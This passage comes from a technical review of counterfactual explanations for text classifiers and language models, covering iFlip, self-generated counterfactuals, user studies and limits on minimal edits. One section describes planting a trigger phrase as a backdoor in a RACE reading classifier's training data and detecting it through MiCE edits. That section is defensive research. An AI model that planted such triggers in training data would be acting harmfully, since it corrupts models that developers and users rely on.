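$$x'_k \leftarrow G(x,\; x'_{k-1},\; y,\; y',\; f_k)$$

G is the language model, x the original text, x′ₖ₋₁ the failed edit, y the original prediction and y′ the target class. The last input, fₖ, is feedback on the failed edit. It can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most affected the prediction, or the language model's criticism of its own edit.

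These signals need different levels of access. The criticism needs only the predicted label, which shows that the edit failed. Confidence needs the classifier's output probabilities, and SHAP and LIME also use only its outputs. Gradient × Input and AttnLRP need white-box access, because Gradient × Input multiplies each embedding by its gradient and AttnLRP passes the prediction back through the network's layers.

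The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B changed BERT's prediction with each signal. FIZLE is the naive prompt with a single attempt.

| Feedback | Access to BERT | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI: premise | SNLI: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | predicted label | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Criticism | predicted label | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| Confidence | probabilities | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
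| SHAP | probabilities | 99.6% | 86.0% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| LIME | probabilities | 99.6% | 85.2% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| AttnLRP | white-box | 99.2% | 85.8% | 52.8% | 60.2% |
| Gradient × Input | white-box | 99.6% | 85.2% | 58.0% | 60.3% |

The white-box signals were no better than the others. This may be partly because language models do not stick to the words on the list and often rephrase the whole sentence.

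An ablation with a smaller writer, OLMo 2 7B, suggests that the type of feedback hardly matters. When the only feedback was that an attempt had failed, iFlip flipped 74.2% of the news predictions, compared with 30.8% for FIZLE. A list of random words raised this to 79.4%, and SHAP's list raised it to 80.2%. When OLMo edited SNLI premises, the flip rate was 67.2% with random words, higher than with any of the attribution methods. However, correct attributions produced about 1% more flips and 11% fewer edits than lists of the least important words.

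Stopping at the first flip mattered much more. When iFlip kept revising successful edits, OLMo's flip rate with confidence feedback fell from 96.4% to 67.7% on film reviews and from 78.4% to 50.7% on news, because later revisions undid earlier successes. On film reviews, most of OLMo's gain from using iFlip instead of FIZLE must come from a better first prompt, since OLMo needed only 0.13 revisions on average.

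The extra flips also came with larger changes. On news articles, the sentence-embedding similarity between Llama's edits and the originals was 0.71 with FIZLE, 0.53 with criticism and 0.47 with confidence. The loss was smaller across all tasks and editing models, where Wang and colleagues report a 4.95% drop in similarity alongside an average gain of 78.8% in flip rate over three other language-model methods. Writing criticism also takes time. The news experiment with OLMo took 17.9 hours with criticism and 7.3 hours with confidence.

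The iFlip comparison didn't include CLOSS, HotFlip or MiCE, so it doesn't establish whether a language model with feedback can match a white-box search. With any single feedback signal, iFlip succeeded on at most 60% of SNLI premises for each of the three language models except OLMo, so a white-box search could still do much better there.

### Newer comparisons

GPT-4-Turbo, released in 2023, is several generations old, so its 42% on QNLI is a poor guide to how well a current model would do. A current model that can run code could also query the classifier or write its own beam search, which would mostly remove the distinction between prompting and searching.

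More recent work has moved towards tasks on which a plain prompt still does badly. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) revises student essays to earn a particular score on one criterion while keeping as much of the student's writing as possible. This is harder than flipping a sentiment label, because an essay meant to earn a 3 can end up too good or too poor.

Their method needs the logits of the language model that writes the revision, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. As in GBDA, adding Gumbel noise to these scores and taking the highest total is a way to sample a token. The Gumbel Machine works backwards from the student's text and finds noise that would have made the model write exactly those words. It then changes the prompt to request a new score and reuses the noise:

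$$y'_t = \arg\max_v \big(\ell_v + \beta\, g_{t,v}\big)$$

Here ℓᵥ is the logit of token v under the new prompt, gₜ,ᵥ is the recovered noise at position t, and β controls how strongly the student's wording persists.

Suppose the student wrote "good", and the recovered noise is 0.9 for "good" and 0.2 for "clear". Under the new prompt, their logits are 1.0 and 2.5. Each word's score is its logit plus β times its noise. With β = 1, the scores are 1.9 and 2.7, so the model writes "clear". With β = 3, they are 3.7 and 3.1, so the model keeps "good".

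McNichols and colleagues measured how well the intended score agreed with a judge model's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On summaries by school students, three baselines, including a request for a minimal edit, reached between 0.10 and 0.33, while the Gumbel Machine reached 0.67. On essays by university students learning English, it reached 0.40 and the best baseline reached 0.33. But the Gumbel Machine also trains its writer model on scored student work, so the noise does not explain the whole difference. The method uses white-box access to the writer model but not to the judge, which is the reverse of HotFlip.

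### Can a language model find its own decision boundary?

Language models now make many of the predictions that people want explained. Someone using a commercial model through a chat window can't access its gradients, but can ask it what change to the input would have changed its answer. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual. Because the same model makes the prediction and writes the edit, one might expect it to identify edits that work.

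*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks small enough to list every possible input. In one, the model reads a person's age and education in ordinary words and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. Running the model on all of them reveals its whole decision boundary, so for any person it is possible to find the closest one who gets the opposite prediction. The other two tasks, about house prices and heart disease, have 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs.

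Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which for numbers divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. They then subtract the distance to the true minimum:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min})$$

Here z is the original, z′ is the model's edit and z_min is the closest input with the opposite prediction. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old and would switch its prediction at age 34. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the smallest valid edit has a distance of (4/79)/2, or 0.025. If the model instead raises the age to 45 and education by five levels, the distance is (15/79 + 5/23)/2, or 0.204, assuming the levels are evenly spaced. This edit is valid, but its excess distance is 0.18, and it wrongly suggests that education had to change.

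When Mayne and colleagues asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always crossed the decision boundary, with an average validity of 97.14% on the income task. But they usually changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid counterfactuals every time on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases, which anyone could guess would be expensive without knowing anything about o3.

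They then asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how they would measure size. Average validity on the income task fell to 36.30%. The valid edits were now close to the minimum, with o3's excess distances at 0.01 to 0.02, but most edits were too small to cross the decision boundary. Such an edit is misleading as an explanation. A doctor, for example, might hear that lower blood pressure would have changed the model's assessment of a patient when it would not have.

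The table shows how often each model found a true minimum when asked for one. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a separate quiz about which of four houses is closest to a given house.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease | Distance quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 98.7% |
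| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% | 100% |

The models that did very well on the quiz still failed at the task, so trouble with the distance formula cannot be the main cause. Mayne and colleagues also reworded the income question 50 times for Llama, and 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary cannot be the main cause either. Changing the distance measure or rewording the request for a counterfactual didn't remove the problem.

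They suspect that the models do not predict their own behaviour. They found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written chains of reasoning. The model compared candidate edits and calculated their distances correctly, but it wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Prompting the model to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%. This fits with ordinary training, which never rewards a language model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

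### Larger models flip more of their own predictions

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. Each model classified a text, edited it to get the opposite label, and then classified the edited version. The table gives the flip rates with the basic prompt.

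| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across both tasks and three kinds of prompt, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. In a regression, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in flip rate. Most of the improvement came from scaling up very small models. Going from Llama 8B to 70B is about three doublings, which at that rate should add about 37 points, but on film reviews it added only 2.5.

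Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. A model must be large enough to edit text competently and flip its own predictions, but neither study shows that increasing its size further helps it locate its decision boundary more precisely.

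The tasks differ too. On the income task, a small edit succeeds only if the model can identify whether its prediction changes at 34 or at 35. In a film review, replacing "dull" with "engaging" will usually move the text well past the decision boundary, so the boundary's exact location matters less. Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts ask for minimal changes, but the resulting edits may be closer to the larger ones that Mayne and colleagues got when their prompts did not mention size.

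One of their examples is a short review that calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. The model replaced all three complaints with praise, and the prediction flipped. One replacement might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close each edit is to the original, which is d(z, z′) in the formula above, but they don't know d(z, z_min). Finding it would mean running the model on every text closer to the original than the edit, and even a short review has far too many of those. They therefore say that they do not claim their edits are the smallest possible.

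White-box search could help here, at least with open models. If HotFlip found a smaller edit that flipped the same model's prediction, that would prove the model's own edit was not minimal. If HotFlip found none, a smaller edit might still exist.

Of the other two prompts in the study, the one that kept the original prediction in the conversation while the model wrote its edit gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings. The one that had the model first list the important words, as guided FIZLE does, gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20 settings. In 15 settings, its edits also best matched the passages that people had marked as evidence, but it did not reliably produce more flips. An edit that changes the words a person would pick can look like a good explanation without affecting the model's answer.

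Neither study covers current models. The seven models that Mayne and colleagues studied came out between mid-2024 and April 2025, and the ten that Kalyvas and colleagues studied all came out in 2024.

### Harder questions and training for self-prediction

Flip rates can be much lower when the edit has to produce a particular answer among several. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each model had to make a small, realistic change to the patient's case that would make a specified wrong option correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid.

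In one success, the question asked for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner. The model changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 units to the target answer of 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with inflamed intestines from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

MedGemma 27B, a model for medical questions, did best, with a valid-edit rate of 63.3% and 87.1% of the original questions answered correctly. The valid-edit rate is stricter than an ordinary flip rate because an edit also had to be plausible and limited in scope. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, so for some questions there may have been no small edit that produced it. Language models made all 900 plausibility judgments, and GPT-4o mini made 837 of them, including those on its own edits.

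Training may help models predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models on the results of experiments that edit a prompt and record whether the model's behaviour changes. The trained models were substantially better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a different test with a hint planted in the prompt. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that such predictions can stay in line with a model's behaviour as that behaviour changes during training, even though the training answers stay fixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict what it will do on related inputs.

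Predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that works, but a model that could predict reliably could use its predictions to sort through candidate edits. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the need for prediction by letting a model call its own API to put the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. For counterfactuals, this would amount to iFlip with one model in both roles.

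### Counterfactuals for open-ended output

All the methods so far explain a choice between fixed classes. A language model that writes a story or a news article has no class to flip, and it may write something different each time it receives the same prompt. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, solve this by turning the output into a score. They generate several texts from the prompt, run a classifier on each, and combine the results, for example by taking the mean:

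$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\big(G_i(S)\big)$$

S is the prompt, Gᵢ(S) is the i-th text generated from it, and C is the classifier's score for that text. The user sets a threshold, such as a mean sentiment of zero. A prompt counterfactual is a set of words or sentences whose removal moves the score across the threshold, provided that removing only some of them would not. This minimality requirement is weaker than the one in earlier sections, because a set of three words can qualify even when removing a different single word would also work.

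Their first example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from it, and a sentiment classifier scored them as negative on average, though some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, so "horrible" is a counterfactual explanation. Many of the new stories were still negative. A user who wanted almost no very negative stories would need a different score and threshold, and might find that deleting words from the prompt was never enough.

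The search is simple and needs only the model's outputs. It replaces each word in turn with underscores, generates new texts and recalculates the score. If single words are not enough, it tries combinations, starting with the smallest. For a ten-word headline, testing single words with ten samples per version takes 110 generated articles, including ten for the original headline.

Goethals and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B to write articles from news headlines, and a classifier to label the articles as left, centre or right. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, the classifier labelled eight of each model's ten articles as right. Hiding "RFK" reduced this to three with Llama, and hiding "Trump" reduced it to none with OLMo. But hiding the word "to" also reduced OLMo's count, to one. A headline with a gap in it is an odd prompt, and the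 gap itself may have changed what OLMo wrote.

Ten samples are also too few to give reliable results for headlines near the threshold. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and hiding a word has no effect. There is about a 17% chance that fewer than five of the next ten articles will be right-leaning. With ten words to test, the chance that at least one of them wrongly looks like an explanation is about 84%.

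A test on new headlines suggests that the explanations contain information about what influences OLMo. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words that appeared most often in OLMo's explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines, then chose the 100 unused headlines containing the most of these words. OLMo's articles from these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. The headlines' topics could account for some of that difference, but when the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%, even though the headlines still described the same events.

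## What have counterfactual edits revealed about classifiers?

MiCE changed a classifier's prediction for a film review from positive to negative by changing the review's score from 7/10 to 4/10. The review praises the cast's "outstanding acting abilities" and calls the film fun and stylized. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied heavily on such scores.

One case could be a fluke, so Ross and colleagues looked for a pattern. From MiCE's edits to 5,000 reviews, they kept the 902 that changed at most 5% of the text, because they wanted to find simple shortcuts. For each distinct token t, they compared how often MiCE inserted it with how common it was in the original reviews:

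$$\text{ratio}(t) = \frac{\text{insertions of } t \,/\, \text{all insertions}}{\text{occurrences of } t \,/\, \text{all tokens}}$$

They did the same for removals, and ignored tokens that occurred fewer than ten times.

In a made-up example, MiCE removes 1,000 of the 200,000 tokens in the reviews. "The" accounts for 2% of the removals (20) and 5% of the text (10,000), a ratio of 0.4. "4/10" accounts for 1% of the removals (10) and 0.01% of the text (20), a ratio of 100. Ranking tokens by the number of removals alone would put "the" above "4/10".

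These tokens had the highest ratios:

| Target class | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "4/10", "ridiculous", "horrible", "4", "predictable" | "excellent", "enjoy", "amazing", "entertaining", "10" |
| Negative | "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9", "enjoyable" | "awful", "disappointed", "1", "4", "annoying" |

Nine of the 20 are numbers, and as expected, the edits replace low scores with high ones when the target is positive. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

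The removals are better evidence for this than the insertions, because T5 generates the inserted text and had learned from similar reviews which scores go with which class.

The shortcut works on this data set because a score in the text often gives away the label. The data set's creators labelled each review by the reviewer's own star rating, counting 7 or more as positive and 4 or less as negative. A classifier that relies on such scores will do well on a test set built the same way, so this classifier's accuracy of 95.9% did not reveal the problem.

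Comparing MiCE's edits with human ones is a less reliable way to find shortcuts. On 76 reviews where a person's edit also flipped the prediction, MiCE changed on average only about 30% of the words the person had changed. But the edits that crowd workers made for Kaushik and colleagues also overlapped little with each other, so low overlap doesn't mean the classifier is using the wrong words.

### A bug planted on purpose

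The explanation about ratings is plausible, but nobody knows for certain what the classifier relies on. People can usually think of a plausible explanation for an edit, even when the edit has little to do with how the classifier works. Researchers who plant a bug themselves already know the right answer, so they can check whether the edits lead to it.

Ross and colleagues did this with RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They looked for training passages in which a sentence shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer, and put "It is interesting to note that" in front of that sentence. They altered enough passages for the phrase to appear in 10% of the training data. A classifier trained on this data could learn to pick whichever answer was closest to the phrase.

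The classifier with the planted bug and the ordinary one both scored 84% on the test set, so the bug did not show up in their accuracy. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits for the buggy classifier contained the words "interesting to note that".

One passage describes a father whose four children all went to the same university, and the question asks how many of them did. The classifier correctly answered "all". MiCE added a sentence about their good marks, beginning "It is interesting to note that three of them", and the classifier changed its answer to "three", even though the passage still said that all of them had gone there. Highlighting important words in the original passage could not have exposed this bug, because the added phrase wasn't in it.

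The phrase appears in 17.2% of the edits, so a developer who reads ten at random has an 85% chance of seeing it at least once but only a 53% chance of seeing it at least twice. Someone who doesn't already know about the bug would probably need to see the phrase more than once to notice the problem. The ratio for inserted tokens could also help, since it would identify words that appear far more often in the edits than in ordinary passages.

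Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appears in edits for the ordinary classifier, which is an important comparison. MiCE normally trains T5 on the classifier's own training data. If that data included the altered passages, T5 could have learned to write the phrase in front of correct answers regardless of the classifier. Running the same T5 editor against both classifiers would show whether the phrase appears because of the classifier's shortcut or because of T5's training. A fixed phrase is also easier to recognise than most shortcuts that classifiers learn on their own.

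### Patterns in CLOSS edits

Pope and Fern describe several patterns they noticed while reading CLOSS's edits. They illustrate the patterns with chosen examples and give no counts, so their observations suggest what a classifier may be doing but not how often it does it.

As in the *Columbo* review, a single sentiment word outweighed the rest of a review that begins "Some good movies keep you in front of the TV" and goes on to describe a film without highs and lows. Replacing "good" with "decent" flipped RoBERTa's prediction, although the opening sentence is about other films.

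A third review opens with "absolutely fantastic!" and ends with "fantastic!". CLOSS flipped BERT's prediction by changing "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie". It is unclear whether removing "underrated" or adding a meaningless string caused the flip.

Pope and Fern also found pairs of changes that seemed to work only together. In a review that says a David Lynch film "looks like nothing", CLOSS changed the phrase to "hits like everything". In another, "Excellent documentary" became "Very pathetic".

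The fact that a flip took two changes doesn't establish that they depend on each other, since each might simply contribute half of what is needed. The difference shows up when the classifier also scores each change alone:

$$\text{interaction} = V(AB) - V(A) - V(B)$$

V is how far a change moves the score towards the target class. Suppose flipping the prediction requires a move of 0.5, and changes A and B together move the score by 0.6. If each moves it by 0.3 alone, the interaction is 0 and the effects add up. If each moves it by only 0.05 alone, the interaction is 0.5, and neither change moves the score much without the other. Checking this takes two extra runs of the classifier per pair. Pope and Fern don't report this check, and CLOSS may find pairs with large interactions unusually often because it scores substitutions in combination.

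On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question, Pope and Fern suspect that classifiers rely heavily on words shared by the two texts. Some of their examples support this better than others. In one of the weaker ones, a passage gives the date of Martin Luther's last sermon, and the question asks when his last sermon was. Changing "last" to "new" in the question made RoBERTa predict that the passage no longer answers it. The edit removes a shared word, but it also changes the question's meaning, so a careful reader would agree with the new prediction.

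In the more telling reverse case, the question "Who were the ESPN Deportes commentators for Super Bowl 50?" came with a passage about the channel's broadcasting agreement that doesn't name the commentators. CLOSS replaced "commentators" with "agreements", and the classifier switched to predicting that the passage answers the question. The new question makes no sense, so the word it now shares with the passage is the most obvious explanation for the change.

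Pope and Fern found it far easier to change a classifier's label from "answers" to "does not answer" than the reverse. This fits their explanation, but the same difference would appear in a classifier that relied on the texts' meaning, because a single wrong detail can spoil an answer that needs several right ones.

### Correcting a wrong prediction

When a classifier makes a mistake, a developer can set the correct answer as the target and see what has to change in the text. Ross and colleagues give an example from RACE in which a man called Mark goes up in a small plane with his friend George, who performs tricks. Back on the ground, a shaken Mark thanks George for "those two trips". When George asks what he means, Mark says that it was his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up in the plane, the classifier answered "twice" instead of "only once".

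MiCE changed "two trips" to "two tricks" and rewrote Mark's reply to refer to a single trip. The classifier then gave the right answer. Most of the story was left unchanged, so the developer can focus on the last few sentences, especially the joke.

Ross and colleagues suggest that the developer might investigate whether the classifier fails to understand non-literal language. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier matched "two trips" with "twice" and would have done so without any joke. Testing it on new passages could distinguish these explanations. If the classifier also fails on jokes that contain no misleading number, it has trouble with non-literal language. If it fails whenever a character states a wrong number, even when it is a plain mistake that another character corrects, it is probably matching words.

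Pope and Fern observed that a small edit is often enough to correct a wrong prediction on a film review. Small edits are easy to read, but their size alone is weak evidence about the cause of the error. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and a text near the decision boundary needs only a small edit to change the prediction, whatever caused the mistake.

### Do people predict a classifier better after seeing counterfactuals?

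*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a classifier by measuring whether people who had seen some were better at predicting what it would do with other texts. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the five kinds of explanation tested was a text counterfactual, shown as a series of edits leading from the original across the decision boundary, with the classifier's score at each step.

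In one version of the test, students studied 16 film-review sentences with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new sentences. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new sentences again. In the other version, students predicted the classifier's output for an altered sentence, before and after seeing an explanation for the original. The researchers balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions so that students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

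Before seeing the explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on text. Counterfactuals lowered this by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±13.3, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11. The counterfactuals were also clumsy. For "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", the explanation was "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Students then had to predict the effect of different changes to the same sentence, and it's hard to see how this edit could have helped them. More fluent edits might do better.

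In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 crowd workers study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 30 reviews, a worker guessed the prediction and then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence, with the output updating live. The edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay. Workers saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts on average, but the different groups of workers guessed its predictions correctly only 53% to 61% of the time, when chance is 50%. Since every group could edit, the study doesn't measure whether editing helped.

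Some workers saw highlighted words during the 20 training reviews, and others also saw a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. The list came from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions on thousands of other reviews. Neither kind of help improved the workers' guesses. But on the ten test reviews, where the help was no longer available, workers who had seen the list flipped 31.6% of BERT's predictions, compared with 12.4% for workers who had seen no explanations. Highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients did not lead to more flips. Information about the classifier's behaviour across many texts was therefore more useful for finding new flips than information about one text at a time.

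*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes another experiment, in which people could not predict how a model would behave on edits generated by Polyjuice. The researchers had selected the edits that changed the model's prediction most, so the experiment measured how surprising those edits were, not whether seeing them helps people predict the model's behaviour later.

The clearest benefit comes from a much simpler system, an app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit from five facts, such as body weight and units drunk. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed the app to 127 people. Participants made 40 practice predictions and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units"),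 and a control group saw only a description of the outcome. All participants then made 40 more predictions without help.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% |
| Cause | 61.4% |
| Description only | 59.0% |

The gain of 4.6 points over the control group was statistically significant, but the difference between counterfactuals and causes was not. Five known facts are also much easier to track than the words of a review. With images, *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) found no significant difference in prediction accuracy between people who saw counterfactuals and a control group.

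Showing related counterfactuals together might help people see a pattern. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested this with 207 participants and a classifier that predicts income. One group saw counterfactuals for five similar people, each with a different number of working hours. Another group saw the same target of 50 hours for all five. Participants' later accuracy was 81.6% with separate counterfactuals and 83.9% with shared ones. The main comparison found no significant effect, but a test for a trend across the groups was significant.

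Researchers also ask people to rate counterfactuals, as Wang and colleagues did for *iFlip*. These ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict the classifier's output. In Hase and Bansal's study, students who rated an explanation more highly were not measurably better at making those predictions.

### Explanations in the model's own words

Other studies use the word "counterfactual" for the test questions instead of the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain its answers in ordinary prose. Then 28 people predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

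Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Language models doing the same task gained about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model, so they are not a reliable stand-in for people. None of these participants was shown a counterfactual edit as an explanation, so the small gain is not evidence for or against using one.

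### From edits to a tested claim

The film-review case supports a procedure in which a developer first runs the search on thousands of texts, keeps the smallest edits, and ranks the tokens by how disproportionately the search inserts or removes them. This produces a hypothesis but can't confirm it, because some token will always rank highest.

The hypothesis should be specific enough that a test could disprove it. For example, "the classifier relies on ratings" could become "in a review that contains a rating of 7 or more, lowering only the rating to 4 or less will flip a positive prediction". The developer then tests the hypothesis on reviews that played no part in the ranking. This test requires no search because the hypothesis already determines the edit.

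The test also needs a comparison, such as changing a year or running time in the same reviews. Suppose that lowering the rating flips the classifier's prediction for 120 of 200 new reviews (60%), while changing another number flips it for 6 (3%). The classifier is then responding to ratings specifically, not to any changed number. The 60% also measures how common the problem is, which the original ranking did not. If lowering the rating had flipped the prediction for only 10 reviews, the striking example with 7/10 would have been a rare case.

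The developer could test the planted phrase the same way, by inserting "It is interesting to note that" before wrong answers in new passages and counting how often each classifier switches to those answers. A large difference between the buggy classifier and the ordinary one could not come from the phrases T5 tends to generate, because the test would not use T5.

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the developer can try to remove it, for example by deleting ratings from the training reviews, and then repeat the test on the new classifier. Adding the edits to the training data is riskier because, as Ross and colleagues warn, it could reinforce the shortcut. For example, adding the glowing review with a score of 4/10 as a negative example would train the classifier to rely on the score over the text.

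## What can a counterfactual not show about a model?

Running the classifier on the original text and the edited version confirms that it gives them different predictions. The texts differ only by the edit, so the edit as a whole caused the change. This is true however the search found the edit, as long as the classifier always gives the same output for the same text.

Replacing "best" with "worst" flipped the classifier's prediction for the *Columbo* review. That flip alone does not show that "best" was the reason for the positive prediction, or that the classifier judges other reviews by their superlatives.

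### Idle changes

In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank compares a rejected woman with a better-paid man, but the change of gender contributes nothing to the different prediction. According to Freiesleben, an alternative that is not as close as possible to the original shows only one sufficient way to get a different prediction, not that each change was necessary.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) gives a formal rule against unnecessary changes. One explanation dominates another if both explain the same outcome and the first uses only some of the second's parts. A good explanation is one that no other explanation dominates. "A higher salary" dominates "a higher salary and a different gender", so the bank should have given the shorter explanation.

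With text, a developer can remove unnecessary changes by undoing them one at a time. For example, a search might change the negative review "A dull film with a weak ending" to "A gripping movie with a strong ending", and the prediction becomes positive.

| Step | Text | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo "movie" | A gripping film with a strong ending | positive | leave it undone |
| Undo "gripping" | A dull film with a strong ending | negative | restore "gripping" |
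| Undo "strong" | A gripping film with a weak ending | positive | leave it undone |

After three runs of the classifier, only "gripping" remains. Each successful undo should stay in place when the next one is tried. If "gripping" and "strong" were each enough alone to flip the prediction, undoing them separately from the full edit would make both look unnecessary, even though undoing both would reverse the flip. In that case, the procedure keeps whichever change it tries last, so the order determines the explanation.

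The procedure can also miss a smaller edit. Suppose "The plot works" becomes "Nobody could say the plot doesn't fail", and the classifier handles negation as people do. The edit makes three changes, and undoing any one of them makes the sentence positive again. But undoing both negations leaves "The plot fails", which is negative. To be sure that no part of an edit is enough to change the label, a developer has to test every combination of its changes, which takes 6 runs for three changes and 1,022 for ten. An average MiCE edit to a 200-word review makes about 35 word changes, which have more than 34 billion combinations.

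Even a change that passes this test is necessary for the flip only within that edit. Replacing "best" with "worst" both removes praise and adds a complaint. Replacing "best" with a neutral word such as "longest" would help separate the two effects. If the prediction stayed positive, "best" was not necessary for the positive prediction, and the flip depended on adding "worst".

A stronger claim would be that no edit can flip the prediction without changing "best", but this is false if replacing "ingenious" with "tedious" also flips it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a mathematical study of which kinds of counterfactual explanation are possible, concludes that necessary reasons may not exist. Sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous, especially when each feature has many possible values, as every position in a text does. Both kinds are generally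 intractable to compute, except in restricted settings, such as when features have only two values.

### Smaller edits that the search missed

Every verified flip gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest one:

$$d(x, x_{\min}) \leq d(x, x')$$

If a two-word edit flips a model's prediction, the smallest edit that flips it changes at most two words. Proving that the smallest edit changes exactly two words means ruling out every one-word edit. For a sixty-token review, testing the 1.8 million single substitutions alone would take half an hour at a thousand model runs per second. Proving that a three-word edit is the smallest would also mean ruling out every pair of substitutions, which would take about 50 years at the same speed.

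Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a cheaper way to detect some of the missed edits. They give a method its own output as a new input. Suppose it flips text A by changing two words, which produces text B. A and B have different predictions, so A is also a counterfactual for B, at a distance of two words. If the method now changes five words to flip B, giving text C, it has missed an edit that is three words smaller. They call this excess the inconsistency:

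$$\text{inconsistency} = \max\big(0,\; d(B, C) - d(A, B)\big)$$

They tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews and about 7,000 Newsgroups posts, using the classifiers from the MiCE experiments.

| Method | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: inconsistency in words | Newsgroups: flip rate | Newsgroups: inconsistency in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 0.86 | 87% | 11.11 |
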